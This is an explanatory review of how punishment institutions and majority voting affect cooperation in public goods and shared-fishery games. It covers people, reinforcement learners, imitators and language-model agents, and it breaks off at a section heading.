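# Majority voting and enforced punishment as institutions for cooperation among learning agents

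## The cooperation problem and the agents that face it

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do. Shared fisheries, common pastures and treaties to limit pollution are examples. One remedy is an institution that punishes free riders, agents that share the common benefit but contribute little or nothing. A group can adopt such an institution by majority vote, in which the option backed by more than half of the voters binds every member. Researchers have studied this remedy with paid volunteers, simulated populations and, more recently, AI systems, and most use one of two games.

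### The public goods game

In the linear public goods game, each of n agents receives an endowment of e tokens and decides how many of them, c, to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor r and divides the result equally among all n agents, whoever paid in. An agent's payoff for the round is

payoff = e − c + (r/n) × (sum of all contributions), with 1 < r < n.

The dilemma arises because r is greater than 1 but smaller than n. Each contributed token is worth r tokens to the group, so the group earns most when everyone contributes everything. But the contributor gets back only r/n of a token, which is less than it gave up. An agent that cares only about its own payoff in that round therefore keeps everything, whatever the others do. Universal free riding is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome in which no agent can gain by changing its own choice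 alone.

Take four agents with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, the example used from here on. A contributed token returns 0.4 to its owner and 0.4 to each of the other three. If every agent contributes either all its tokens or none, the payoffs are:

| Agents contributing 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 32 | – |
| Three | 24 | 44 |
| Two | 16 | 36 |
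| One | 8 | 28 |
| None | – | 20 |

A contributor that switches to free riding gains 12 tokens in every row (32 becomes 44, 24 becomes 36, and so on), while each of the other three loses 8. If all four switch, each ends with 20 tokens instead of 32. In any mixed group, a free rider earns exactly 20 tokens more than a contributor, because both receive the same share of the pool but only the free rider keeps its endowment.

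Experimenters usually repeat the game for about ten rounds. If everyone knows which round is the last, selfish and fully rational agents are still predicted to contribute nothing. Nobody has a reason to contribute in the last round, so nobody can encourage others to do so by contributing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the end is uncertain, this reasoning no longer holds, and cooperation can continue because agents expect future rounds.

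### The shared fishery

In the other standard game, agents draw on a common resource instead of contributing to one. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a version for language models called GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). In its fishery, five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately and simultaneously how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons, and a run lasts at most 12 months.

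If each of the five fishers takes 10 tons, the 50 tons left grow back to 100, so the group can go on like this indefinitely. If one fisher instead takes 20 tons in the first month, the stock drops to 40 and recovers only to 80. From then on, the five can take at most 8 tons each without shrinking it further. The greedy fisher gains 10 tons at once but, if everyone adjusts to the smaller catch, loses 2 tons in each of the remaining eleven months. Even a selfish agent can therefore benefit from early restraint if it trusts the others to hold back. If it expects them to empty the lake, restraint gains it nothing. In the last month, it has no selfish reason to leave any fish. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, accordingly treat a variant of the game as a sequential social dilemma, in which agents cooperate through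 a series of moves rather than a single choice.

The fishery is harder for a learner than the public goods game because the damage arrives later than the gain. In 2024 Piatti and colleagues tested models on the fishery and on two matching games, about a pasture and a polluted river, where the models did worse. Across all three games the best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs, and most of the weaker models exhausted it almost at once. Newer models have long replaced those, but *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still used the fishery as a test bed, with teams of three and five agents. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder version. Between rounds the stock grows by g × R × (1 − R/K), where R is the stock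 left after the harvest, K is the most the environment can support and g is a growth rate. Growth is fastest when R is half of K and close to zero when R is small, so an overfished stock recovers slowly. The agents also aren't told the payoff rule and have to infer it from experience.

### Agents that learn from what they earn

Of these learners, people have been studied the longest. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) had 616 participants in Lausanne, mostly students, play exactly the four-person game above for nine rounds in fixed groups. Contributions fell from 49% of the endowment to 18% when players saw only their own earnings after each round, and from 47% to 29% when they saw only their groupmates' contributions. Across 237 such games, contributions fell by an average of 2.4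 percentage points a round. Contributions rarely reach zero, though, as Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) point out in *The stability of conditional cooperation*.

Researchers disagree about why contributions fall. One explanation is that most people are conditional cooperators, who give as long as others give and cut back when others disappoint them. Another is that most people want to earn money, misunderstand the game at first and learn by playing that contributing loses them money. The Lausanne results favour the second explanation. Contributions fell faster when the information players received about their groupmates included earnings, although a player who understood the game could have worked these out. Before the main game, 82% of participants also contributed to a pool shared with computers playing at random, where contributing helped no other person. In the experiments of *The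 Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, people grouped with random computer players moved towards the income-maximising choice, even though there were no other people to disappoint them.

That does not rule out conditional cooperation. Many people say they would match the others' contributions when asked in advance how they would respond to each level. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a simulated conditional cooperator for comparison. Its contributions fell from 48% of its endowment to 7% in ten rounds with no confusion built into it, so either confusion or conditional cooperation can produce the familiar decline. The difference probably matters for punishment, because a confused learner may have to pay a fine before it changes its behaviour, whereas a conditional cooperator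 may need only the assurance that a fine will keep the others contributing.

Simulated imitators are simpler. Each agent now and then compares itself with another and may adopt the other's strategy, which biologists and economists call social learning. In the rule that Gupta and colleagues use for their simulated imitators, the chance that agent i copies agent k is

1 / (1 + exp(−δ × (payoff of k − payoff of i))),

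where the payoffs are recent averages and δ sets how strongly agents respond to the difference. Put the running example into it with δ at 0.1. A contributor on 24 tokens that meets the free rider on 44 copies it with probability 0.88; the free rider copies the contributor with probability 0.12. Because the gap within a group is always 20 tokens in the free rider's favour, this process eats away at cooperation until nobody contributes. Comparison between groups can run the other way, since a member of a fully cooperating group earns 32 and a member of a collapsed one earns 20.

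Reinforcement learners change their behaviour by trial and error to raise their own accumulated reward. The usual example is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation it can recognise. After each round, it moves the estimate for the action it just took slightly towards the sum of the reward it received and the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries one at random. In the running example, keeping 20 tokens earns 12 more than contributing them, whatever the others do, and with enough rounds the estimates in the table reflect this difference.

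Simulations mostly support this. The Q-learners in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) drifted towards defection but settled at defecting with a probability of about 0.7. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024), agents on a grid played in groups of five, and cooperation emerged only above a multiplier of about 3.29. At that multiplier, a contributor gets back roughly 0.66 per token, well above the 0.4 in the running example.

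One exception is *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), in which pairs of Q-learners played a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player form of the problem. When the gains from cooperation were large, they cooperated much of the time, although defection was always the better reply. Their play went in irregular cycles. When the estimated value of cooperating fell below that of defecting, both switched to defection. The estimated value of defecting then dropped almost immediately because both were defecting, and they returned to cooperation. Slow learning can also hide the drift toward defection. In Bin Tareaf's comparison, a simple reinforcement learner's cooperation rate fell by only 3 percentage points over ten rounds.

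### Agents that learn only from text

A language-model agent plays by reading a prompt and writing a reply. In these experiments nobody retrains the model between rounds. The program that runs the game adds the latest results to the prompt, and any adaptation is a response to that longer text. The prompt in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) gives the payoff rule, states that the model will play many rounds with the same group, and specifies a reply consisting of a whole number from 0 to 20 and a reason of at most twelve words. It also includes the true statement that everyone ends up better off when contributions are high, which nudges the model toward contributing more.

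The model therefore lacks the pressure that moves the other learners, because its weights stay the same whatever it earns. The free rider's 44 tokens are just a figure in the prompt. Whether the model starts to free ride depends on how its training disposes it to respond to such a history. Bin Tareaf had complete results in the four-player game for eleven small open-weight models. Contributions ended higher than they began in seven of them, at the same level in three and lower in one. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes through 360 combinations of settings. Average contributions rose slightly at every size, while the human players in the comparison data gave 0.91 tokens less each round.

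When a prompt told the largest of these models what the other agents gave on average, Teo found that it adjusted its own contribution about as steeply as human conditional cooperators do. In the repeated game it hardly used that ability, and it generally kept contributing even in a round announced as the last. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level of play that they learned to associate with this type of game during training, and then hold it. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) reports that more history improved agents' play in a repeated public goods game mainly when the history had a visible trend, and that removing the trend removed most of the benefit. The agents seem to have been extrapolating the trend more than working out what the others would do.

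These are small models, and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional deliberation mode in those that had one. Models trained to reason at length can behave quite differently. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play a public goods game with optional sanctions. Agents running on o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed a quarter of their endowment or less in 69% of cases, and their contributions drifted to zero. Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens out of 20.

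More recent models show the same spread. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 of them and found cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates fell across successive generations of OpenAI's small models and rose across Google's. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases through round nine and never in round ten. A language-model agent may free ride from the start, start gradually, or never do it, and one model's behavior is weak evidence of how its successor will behave.

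### Punishment and the choice of a rule

Under peer punishment, an individual gives up some of its own payoff to reduce another's. Piedrahita and colleagues let a member spend one token to remove three from another member. A contributor with 24 tokens could spend 2 to reduce the lone free rider's total from 44 to 38, leaving itself with 22. Each member decides whether to punish, whom to punish, and how severely.

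In pool punishment, members pay in advance for a common fund or authority that punishes free riders. If each of the four agents paid 2 tokens at the start of a round, the fund would hold 8 tokens, and the members would bear that cost even if everyone then contributed to the public good. An agent that contributes to the public good but skips the fee is a second-order free rider.

A formal sanction is a fine set by rule and applied automatically or by an authority, with no case-by-case decisions. An example is a fixed deduction for anyone who contributes fewer than 20 tokens. The size of the fine should be compared with the 12 tokens a player gains by free riding. A prepaid fund that levies a fixed fine is both a formal sanction and pool punishment, because "pool" describes who pays and when, while "formal" describes who has discretion. If a computer applies the fine at no charge, the game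 leaves out the cost of enforcement, and the institution looks cheaper than it would be elsewhere.

Voting adds an earlier stage, in which the group chooses the rule its members will play under. In Faulkner and colleagues' fishery, candidate leaders draft harvesting policies and the other agents elect one by plurality (most votes wins, even if that is less than half). Everyone then decides privately how much to catch, so the winning policy guides the agents but doesn't force them. Gupta and colleagues have each agent propose a limit on catches. If the proposals are numbers, the median becomes the group's limit. Language-model agents instead vote on proposals written in words. In Piedrahita and colleagues' study, agents don't vote. Each round, every agent joins either an institution with punishments and rewards or one without, and plays only with those who made the same choice. Unlike the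 result of a majority vote, an institution's rules bind only the agents that join it.

An agent's interests can conflict between the two stages. An agent that would keep its 20 tokens whenever it could may still prefer a rule that stops everyone from doing so, because 32 tokens minus its share of the enforcement costs can easily exceed 20. An agent that can reason through the payoffs can see this before trying either rule, but one that learns only from its own earnings has to play under a rule for a while to learn how much it earns there.

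## How punishment changes what a learning agent does

### How large a fine must be

In the running example, free riding gains an agent 12 tokens. Suppose an institution catches a free rider with probability q and takes F tokens from it. The average gain from free riding is then 12 − qF, and free riding stops paying when

qF > 12.

If the institution catches every free rider, any fine above 12 tokens makes contributing the best choice, whatever the others do. If it catches half of them, the fine must exceed 24 tokens. (In other versions of the game, the 12 becomes e × (1 − r/n).) Four selfish agents that can work this out all contribute, so each earns 32 tokens and nobody pays a fine.

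Raising the fine F can't always make up for a low chance of detection q, because an agent may have only that round's earnings to lose. In that case, a lone free rider has 44 tokens to lose, so no fine deters it unless q is above 27%. Once cooperation has collapsed and all four agents free ride, each has only 20 tokens to lose, so q must be above 60%.

A fixed fine on every agent that gives fewer than 20 tokens is the same whether the agent withholds one token or all of them, so a selfish agent gives everything or nothing. The institution could instead fine agents for each token they withhold. Withholding a token gains an agent 0.6, so the fine per token must exceed 0.6/q, or 1.2 tokens if the institution catches half of the offenders. At that rate, an agent caught giving nothing still pays 24 tokens, as before, but one caught a single token short pays only 1.2.

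Enforcers also sometimes fine contributors by mistake. If they do so with probability w, a contributor loses wF on average, and the condition becomes (q − w)F > 12.

A fine below the threshold can leave everyone worse off. With a certain fine of 10 tokens, a lone free rider ends with 34, still more than the 32 it would earn by contributing. Selfish agents all free ride, pay up and end with 10 tokens each, where they would have had 20 with no fine at all, unless the institution hands the money back. (People who have themselves voted for a weak fine may respond differently.)

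### What people do when they can punish

The inequality assumes that agents carry out the punishment. But when punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, a selfish agent that will not meet the same people again has no reason to do it, and a threat that is never carried out doesn't deter anyone. Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested this prediction in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, where 112 students played the same game as in the running example. Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and the order varied between students. "Partners" stayed in the same group of four. For "Strangers", the computer usually drew new groups from 24 people every round.

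In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each groupmate had contributed and could assign each one up to ten punishment points. Each point removed 10% of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30. The other players appeared on the screen in a shuffled order every round, so nobody could build a reputation or take revenge on a particular person for an earlier round.

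| Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | Strangers, no punishment | Strangers, punishment | Partners, no punishment | Partners, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Last round | 1.9 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of Partners contributed everything, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. Strangers never settled on a common level. Their most frequent contribution in the last round with punishment was 15 tokens, which only 14% of them chose.

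Punishment size partly explains this difference. In Fehr and Gächter's regressions, each token by which a player fell short of the others' average drew an extra 0.42 punishment points or so among Partners and 0.24 among Strangers. At the average contributions in the table, a Partner earned about 30 tokens before punishment and a Stranger about 27. Withholding a token therefore cost a Partner roughly 1.3 tokens in punishment, twice the 0.6 gained by keeping it, but cost a Stranger only about 0.65. This estimate is rough because it applies average earnings to everyone, but it puts Partners well above the deterrence threshold and Strangers barely above it.

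Most players who gave less than the maximum and were punished gave more in the next round. This happened in 89% of cases among Partners, with an average increase of 4.6 tokens, and in 78% among Strangers, with an average increase of 3.8. In the first round, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. They were ahead by round four among Partners but only by round nine among Strangers, so a three-round experiment would have shown only the losses. In the last round, groups with punishment earned about 20% more among Partners and 10% more among Strangers.

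Fehr and Gächter think people paid to punish strangers out of anger. They asked other students to imagine meeting a groupmate who had given 2 tokens when the rest had given 14 to 18, and the average anger was 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the rest had given only 3 to 7, the average was 3.8. People who had contributed more than average also received a few punishment points. Some of these points were perhaps antisocial punishment, which is aimed at those who gave as much as the punisher or more.

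People also reacted to the punishment rule before they had experienced its effects. When punishment became possible after ten rounds without it, contributions jumped in the very next round, and when it was removed, they fell just as quickly. A fresh start may explain part of the jump but is unlikely to explain the fall. Fehr and Gächter argue that models of selfish agents that learn only from past earnings cannot produce these immediate changes, because such an agent cannot expect a punishment it has not yet received.

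### Why learners may need more than the inequality requires

A reinforcement learner doesn't know the detection probability q or the fine F, so it has to estimate the value of free riding from the rounds in which it tried it. With a fine of 42 tokens and a 30% chance of detection, the average fine is 12.6 tokens. That exceeds the 12 tokens gained by free riding, which is enough to deter an agent that knows the odds. But a learner that free rides three times has a 34% chance of escaping detection all three times, and it would then have seen only gains from free riding. Frequent small fines are easier to learn from than rare large ones with the same average.

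How the fine is calculated also affects learning. If the fine is charged per withheld token, a learner that raises its contribution from 0 to 5 tokens gets a smaller fine. If the fine is a fixed amount for contributing anything below 20, the same learner pays as much as before and also loses tokens on its contribution. It then has to try the full 20 by chance to discover that contributing leaves it better off.

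Learners also have to try actions at random, which gets them fined. An agent that picks one of two actions at random in 10% of rounds will free ride in 5% of them, however well it has learned not to. If every free ride brings a fine of 24 tokens, the agent loses an average of 1.2 tokens a round and learns little from it. Punishers explore too if they are also learners. If they act at random in a fifth of cases and otherwise punish only free riders, they will miss 10% of free riders and punish 10% of contributors, so the fine must rise from 12 tokens to more than 15 to deter free riding.

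Imitators need a larger fine than calculating agents do, because they respond to the free rider's lead of 20 tokens over a contributor rather than to the 12 tokens gained by free riding. A fine of 15 that is certain to be imposed makes a calculating agent contribute. It still leaves the free rider with 29 tokens and the contributor with 24, so an imitator is more likely to copy the free rider. The fine has to exceed 20 to reverse this, and has to be higher still if contributors also pay to punish.

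Punishment may be the hardest behaviour for an agent to learn. Turning a free rider into a contributor brings each of the other three agents 8 tokens a round, so a contributor that spends 4 tokens on a punishment that works recovers them after one round. But the other two agents get the same 8 tokens without spending any on punishment. The punisher also has to connect a later gain with an earlier cost while everyone else's behaviour is changing. People who are angry at a free rider can punish without learning this connection, but a reinforcement learner has no such motive unless its designer adds one.

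### Learners under automatic punishment

Researchers can study how a fine affects learning agents by building it into the rules, so that no agent has to learn to punish. None of the reinforcement learners in these studies votes, which at least separates the effect of the punishment from the effect of choosing it.

*Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, each playing the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators earned 1 each, and two defectors earned nothing. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 1.1 and the cooperator lost 0.1. In each round, a cooperator punished all its defecting neighbours with probability 0.2. Each punishment reduced the defector's payoff by p and the cooperator's by c. Without punishment, about 47% of the agents cooperated.

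Here, an agent gains 0.1 by defecting against a cooperator, and the cooperator punishes one time in five, so the deterrence inequality requires a fine above 0.5. This applies only next to cooperators, because defectors don't punish. Next to a defector, a cooperator loses its usual 0.1 and, on average, another 0.2c by punishing. Punishment therefore makes cooperation more attractive where cooperators are common and less attractive where they are rare.

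When the punishing cost was low, cooperation rose smoothly as the fine increased. When it was high, there was almost no cooperation until the fine reached a critical range, above which most of the population cooperated. With a punishing cost of 0.4, nearly all agents defected at a fine of 0.62, but cooperation was high at 0.63. Below that point, cooperation was far lower than the 47% reached without punishment, because agents learned to defect to avoid the cost of punishing. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise against punishing when the fine is weak.

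Near the jump, the outcome depended on what had happened earlier in the run. With a fine of 1 and a punishment cost of 0.525, small clusters of cooperators survived the early decline and spread across the grid in one run, but died out in another with identical settings. The agents had learned to cooperate if they counted at least two cooperators among themselves and their four neighbours, and to defect otherwise, so a compact cluster could grow but an isolated cooperator switched to defecting. When the researchers raised the punishment cost step by step and then lowered it again, the level of cooperation at a given cost depended on whether the cost was rising or falling. A real institution with this property could lose cooperation during a brief budget shortfall and fail to regain it when the money returned. It is less clear whether a small group would behave this way, because the clusters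 need room to form.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison between the deterrence condition and what learners do. The agents are neural networks that adjust the probability of each action according to the reward that follows. In the public goods game, five agents each hold an endowment of 1 and the multiplier is 3, so an agent gains 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 by free riding. Each of the four others can fine a free rider by δ. The deterrence condition is therefore 4δ > 0.4, so any δ above 0.1 should work.

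In the simulations, a fine of 0.2 per punisher was enough only if punishing cost the punisher 0.4 or less. At higher costs the agents did not learn to contribute reliably, even though a free rider punished in full by all four others loses 0.8, twice what it gains. With fines of 0.3 or more, the agents reached full cooperation at every cost tested, up to 1.4. Tang and colleagues describe the results as highly consistent with their theory, which is generous, since the learners needed a fine two to three times the theoretical minimum. The cost of punishing cancels out in the derivation because an agent bears it whether or not it contributes. But it probably acts as noise for a learner, because while many others are free riding, large deductions unrelated to the agent's own contribution hide the small advantage of contributing.

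The method, called APC, varies how hard and how often an agent punishes. Each agent trains a second network to predict which action by another agent would hurt the first agent's reward most. The agent treats an action as defection if the network gives that action a higher probability than an even split across all actions would, and it scales the fine by how harmful the action looks. In a version of the public goods game with partial contributions, giving nothing drew the full fine, two intermediate choices drew 79% and 70% of it, and a full contribution drew none.

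The agent starts with a punishment probability of 1. It then divides the past into periods and subtracts the fraction in which the other agent's defections did not fall. If defections did not fall in 3 of 10 periods, it punishes with probability 0.7. The probability stays high, however, when defections are already rare, since punishment may be keeping them rare.

Tang and colleagues also tried the method in four games in which agents move around a small map, including one about collecting coins and one about clearing snow, and removed parts of it to see which mattered. Without the trained detector, the group's reward fell from 24.6 to almost zero in the coin game and from 119.6 to 31.8 in the snow game. Fixing the probability of punishment at 1 made almost no difference (24.6 and 119.5), because agents that can learn soon stopped defecting and there was little left to punish. The adjustable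 probability saved resources only against opponents programmed never to change. The detector therefore accounted for most of the method's effect, as one would expect from the deterrence condition, because a punisher that can't tell defectors from contributors leaves q and w nearly equal.

### Learners that have to learn to punish

APC computes the punishment by formula. Its agents learn whether to cooperate, but they can't decide that punishing isn't worth it, so none of them can become a second-order free rider. Tang and colleagues compared them with agents that used other learning methods. Most of these other agents had to choose whether to punish, as they chose any other action, and many never learned to do it well. Another method gave agents an artificial bonus for punishing in line with the group's view, and in the coin game both agents ended up punishing every action and collecting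 no coins. The comparison shows how valuable a commitment to punish can be, but it is uneven, because the APC agents start with a commitment that most of the others would have had to learn.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) had already shown the order in which agents learn these lessons. Groups of eight agents, drawn from a population of twelve, foraged for berries. One kind was poisonous, but its effect set in only after 100 steps, and agents without a rule never learned to avoid it. In another condition, eating the poisonous berry marked the eater in a colour that the others could see. Any agent could fire a beam at another, in which case the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the target was marked, the shooter also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

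The agents had to become competent at enforcing the rule before they learned to follow it. They first stopped firing at unmarked targets, then became better at hitting marked ones, and then began to avoid the forbidden berry. Adding a pointless taboo on a harmless berry gave the agents more practice at enforcing rules, and they went on to break the rules less often. None of the populations with the extra taboo slid back into punishing indiscriminately, as some with only the useful rule did. However, the extra rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. Berries regrew quickly enough that agents hardly competed for them, so the study is evidence about learning to enforce a rule rather than about solving a social dilemma.

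In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) studied the same kind of decision in a real dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma. Five agents played it in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each experiment 20 times. Each agent was a deep Q-learner, which estimates values with a neural network instead of a table. It had separate networks for playing, punishing and, in some versions, choosing a partner. Under direct punishment, an agent could punish the partner it had just played with. Under third-party punishment, agents outside the pair decided whether to punish. Each agent had a public reputation, which rose by 1 for cooperating and by 2 for punishing a defector, and fell by 1 for defecting and by 3 for punishing a cooperator.

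An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. In one version, an agent that punished a defector got 7 points back, for a net loss of 3, and no population learned to punish or cooperated. In the other, the punisher got 12 points back, for a net gain of 2, and every population converged to cooperation.

The failure is the more informative result, because these populations had the remedy theorists often propose for second-order free riding. Punishing defectors improved an agent's reputation, and agents could use reputations to choose their partners. In principle, a punisher could make up for the 3 points it lost per punishment by being a more attractive partner, but this benefit was too small. In preliminary tests with third-party punishers, cooperation was lower when the punishers could see reputations while deciding whether to punish than when they saw only what the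 players had just done.

In the version where direct punishment could benefit the punisher, agents punished cooperators and defectors alike for about the first 140 episodes. This gave nobody a reason to cooperate, and total reward fell. Agents then learned that punishing defectors increased their own reward when defectors were common, and cooperation rose quickly around episode 350. As defectors became scarce, punishing them brought less reward, and punishment fell to its lowest level by about episode 475. Where agents met partners at random, this produced small cycles in which free riding gradually increased and punishment returned.

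Third-party punishment produced cooperation sooner and at a slightly higher level, but the agents never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so fast that the agents had too few defectors left to practise punishing. Populations with both kinds of punishment cooperated fastest and most, yet they earned the least reward, since every interaction gave agents two chances to make a mistake that lost them a lot of reward. Total reward was highest under direct punishment with partner selection. Partner selection made less difference than the kind of punishment. It helped populations with direct punishment somewhat and slightly slowed those with third-party punishers.

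All this depended on a reward for punishing, and the simulation supplied most of it. The offender lost 3 points and the punisher received 12, so at least 9 points of every reward came from outside the group. A group without this outside source would have to take those points from its own members, as in Köster and colleagues' berry game, where the punisher's 35 points came out of the offender's loss.

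## Who pays for enforcement

Few groups have an outside source of rewards for their punishers, so members usually have to pay for enforcement themselves. Suppose the four agents in the running example each pay 2 tokens a round to fund an enforcer. If all four contribute and pay the fee, each earns 30 tokens, 10 more than when everyone free rides. But an agent that contributes its 20 tokens and skips the fee earns 32, as long as the other three still fund the enforcer. Enforcement is therefore also a public good that members can free ride on, because deterrence benefits every member, whoever paid for it.

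### What a member saves by not paying

An agent is more tempted to skip the fee when the enforcer would stay without it. If the enforcer needs all 8 tokens to stay, an agent that skips the fee saves 2 tokens now, but its payoff drops from 30 to 20 once cooperation has collapsed. A selfish agent that foresees this will pay. If 6 tokens are enough, one agent can skip the fee without driving the enforcer away, and all four agents can see that. In a large group, a single fee rarely decides whether the enforcer stays.

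Evasion therefore needs a penalty of its own. If the enforcer notices an unpaid fee with probability q₂ and fines the evader F₂ tokens, paying is the better choice when

q₂F₂ > 2.

This threshold is much lower than the 12 tokens for free riding, and detection should be easy because the enforcer collects the fees. If an institution imposes a single fine for both offences, the expected fine has to exceed 14 tokens. An agent that neither contributes nor pays the fee saves 12 + 2 = 14 tokens, and an agent that already expects the fine for one offence has no reason to avoid the other.

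Peer punishment has no fee, but a contributor that never punishes still saves money whenever someone free rides. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, calculated what this does to reinforcement learners. Their ten agents could contribute, contribute and punish, free ride, or stay out of the game for a fixed reward. The pull of learning towards punishing, minus its pull towards merely contributing, was

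−k × (sum of the other agents' probabilities of free riding),

where k is the cost of punishing one free rider. With k at 0.35 and nine others who each free ride a tenth of the time, the difference is about −0.32. It is never positive, and it reaches zero only when nobody free rides. Learning therefore wears punishment away for as long as there is anyone to punish, and in this model the population ended without cooperation from every starting point.

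Cooperation became stable when punishers also fined contributors who did not punish, but only in populations that started with or happened to reach a large share of punishers. The learners reached that share in one of three sample runs. Dong and colleagues found a larger stable region when they made contributors and punishers tend to copy whichever of the two types was more common. However, selfish learners would have no reason to develop this tendency themselves.

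Fining the agents that don't punish also reduces an agent's own payoff, so some members can again leave it to others. These third-order free riders would need punishing in turn, and so on without end. Also, when everyone contributes, there is no one to punish, so agents can't tell which members would have punished a free rider.

A common fund deals with both difficulties. Members pay before anyone knows whether there will be free riders, so an unpaid fee is visible even in a fully cooperative group. The same 2 tokens finance both penalties, so an agent can leave the fining of non-payers to others only by withholding its fee. The fund already fines that, so there is no separate third-order offence to punish. This assumes that the authority actually imposes the fines, and someone may still have to monitor the authority.

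### Imitators who can stay out of the game

Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, tested this reasoning on simulated imitators. Random groups of five from a population of 100 play a public goods game in which a contribution costs 1 and gives the other members 3 to share. A contributor gets nothing back from its own contribution. If all contribute, each earns 2, and if none do, each earns 0. An agent follows one of five strategies:

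- Contributors pay into the public good and never punish.
- Free riders join the game and pay nothing.
- Non-participants stay out and earn 1, whatever the others do.
- Peer punishers contribute, then spend 0.7 on each free rider in their group to take 0.7 from it.
- Pool punishers contribute and also pay 0.7 into a punishment fund in advance. Each free rider in the group loses 0.7 for every pool punisher.

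With second-order punishment, contributors who don't pay into the fund lose as much as free riders do. The payoffs below are for an agent that joins four pool punishers.

| The fifth member | Fund fines only free riders | Fund also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Pool punisher | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Contributor who doesn't pay the fund | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Free rider | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the left column, the fund deters free riding but rewards members for not paying. In the right column, paying is the best choice.

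Agents learn by the copying rule described earlier for imitators. The exact results assume strong imitation, where lower earners always copy higher earners and a coin toss settles ties. Occasionally an agent switches to a random strategy instead. If these switches are rare enough, almost the whole population uses one strategy at any time, and a new strategy either spreads to everyone or vanishes before the next one appears. The long-run outcome then depends only on which strategies can replace which others.

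If participation is compulsory, free riders take over. A lone pool punisher among free riders earns −1.7 while they earn about 0, so nobody copies it. If agents can stay out, they earn 1 by doing so, which is more than free riders earn from one another, so everyone leaves the game. A lone pool punisher then finds no partners and also earns 1. If a second agent copies it by chance, the two can play together and earn 1.3 each, and their strategy spreads. This works only if the fee for the punishment fund is low enough. With a fee above 1, agents would earn more by staying out than in a fully cooperative group.

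Ordinary contributors can restart the game in the same way, but free riders then exploit them, everyone leaves again, and the cycle repeats. Each repetition gives punishers another chance. These are the long-run shares for a population of 100:

| Punishment available | Non-payers and non-punishers go free | Second-order punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Pool only | Pool punishers 14%, each other strategy 29% | Pool punishers 100% |
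| Peer only | Peer punishers 94% | Peer punishers 94% |
| Both | Peer punishers 95%, pool punishers 0.3% | Pool punishers 100% |

Without second-order punishment, contributors that never punish replace pool punishers because they don't pay the punishment fee. Peer punishers last much longer because they spend nothing on punishment when everyone contributes. A contributor that never punishes then earns the same as they do and takes over only by chance, with a probability of 1 in 100. When that happens, free riders take over next and the cycle starts again.

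Second-order punishment makes no difference to peer punishers because they never use it. They could recognise a non-punisher only if a free rider were also present, and random switches between strategies are so rare that the population never contains more than two strategies at once. When both systems are available, pool punishers take over only after peer punishment has broken down by chance, and then nothing can displace them. This stable system lowers everyone's income from 2 to 1.3, because members pay into the fund even when there is nobody to punish.

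The pool's success depends on generous assumptions. Its fines don't shrink when there are many offenders, so it can't run out of money, and nobody punishes contributors out of spite. The result also depends on the option to leave, which is missing from many problems, such as protecting the global climate. However, pool punishment with fines for non-payers tolerates much more random switching than peer punishment, which collapses when about one update in a hundred is random.

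More recent theory has tried to ease the second-order problem by varying the payoffs from the public good. Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment*, found that making payoffs depend on the state of the game partly relieved the problem under certain conditions. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) analyses a multiplier that varies with the mix of strategies. Neither approach is as general a remedy as charging those who don't pay for enforcement.

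### Whether people choose the fund

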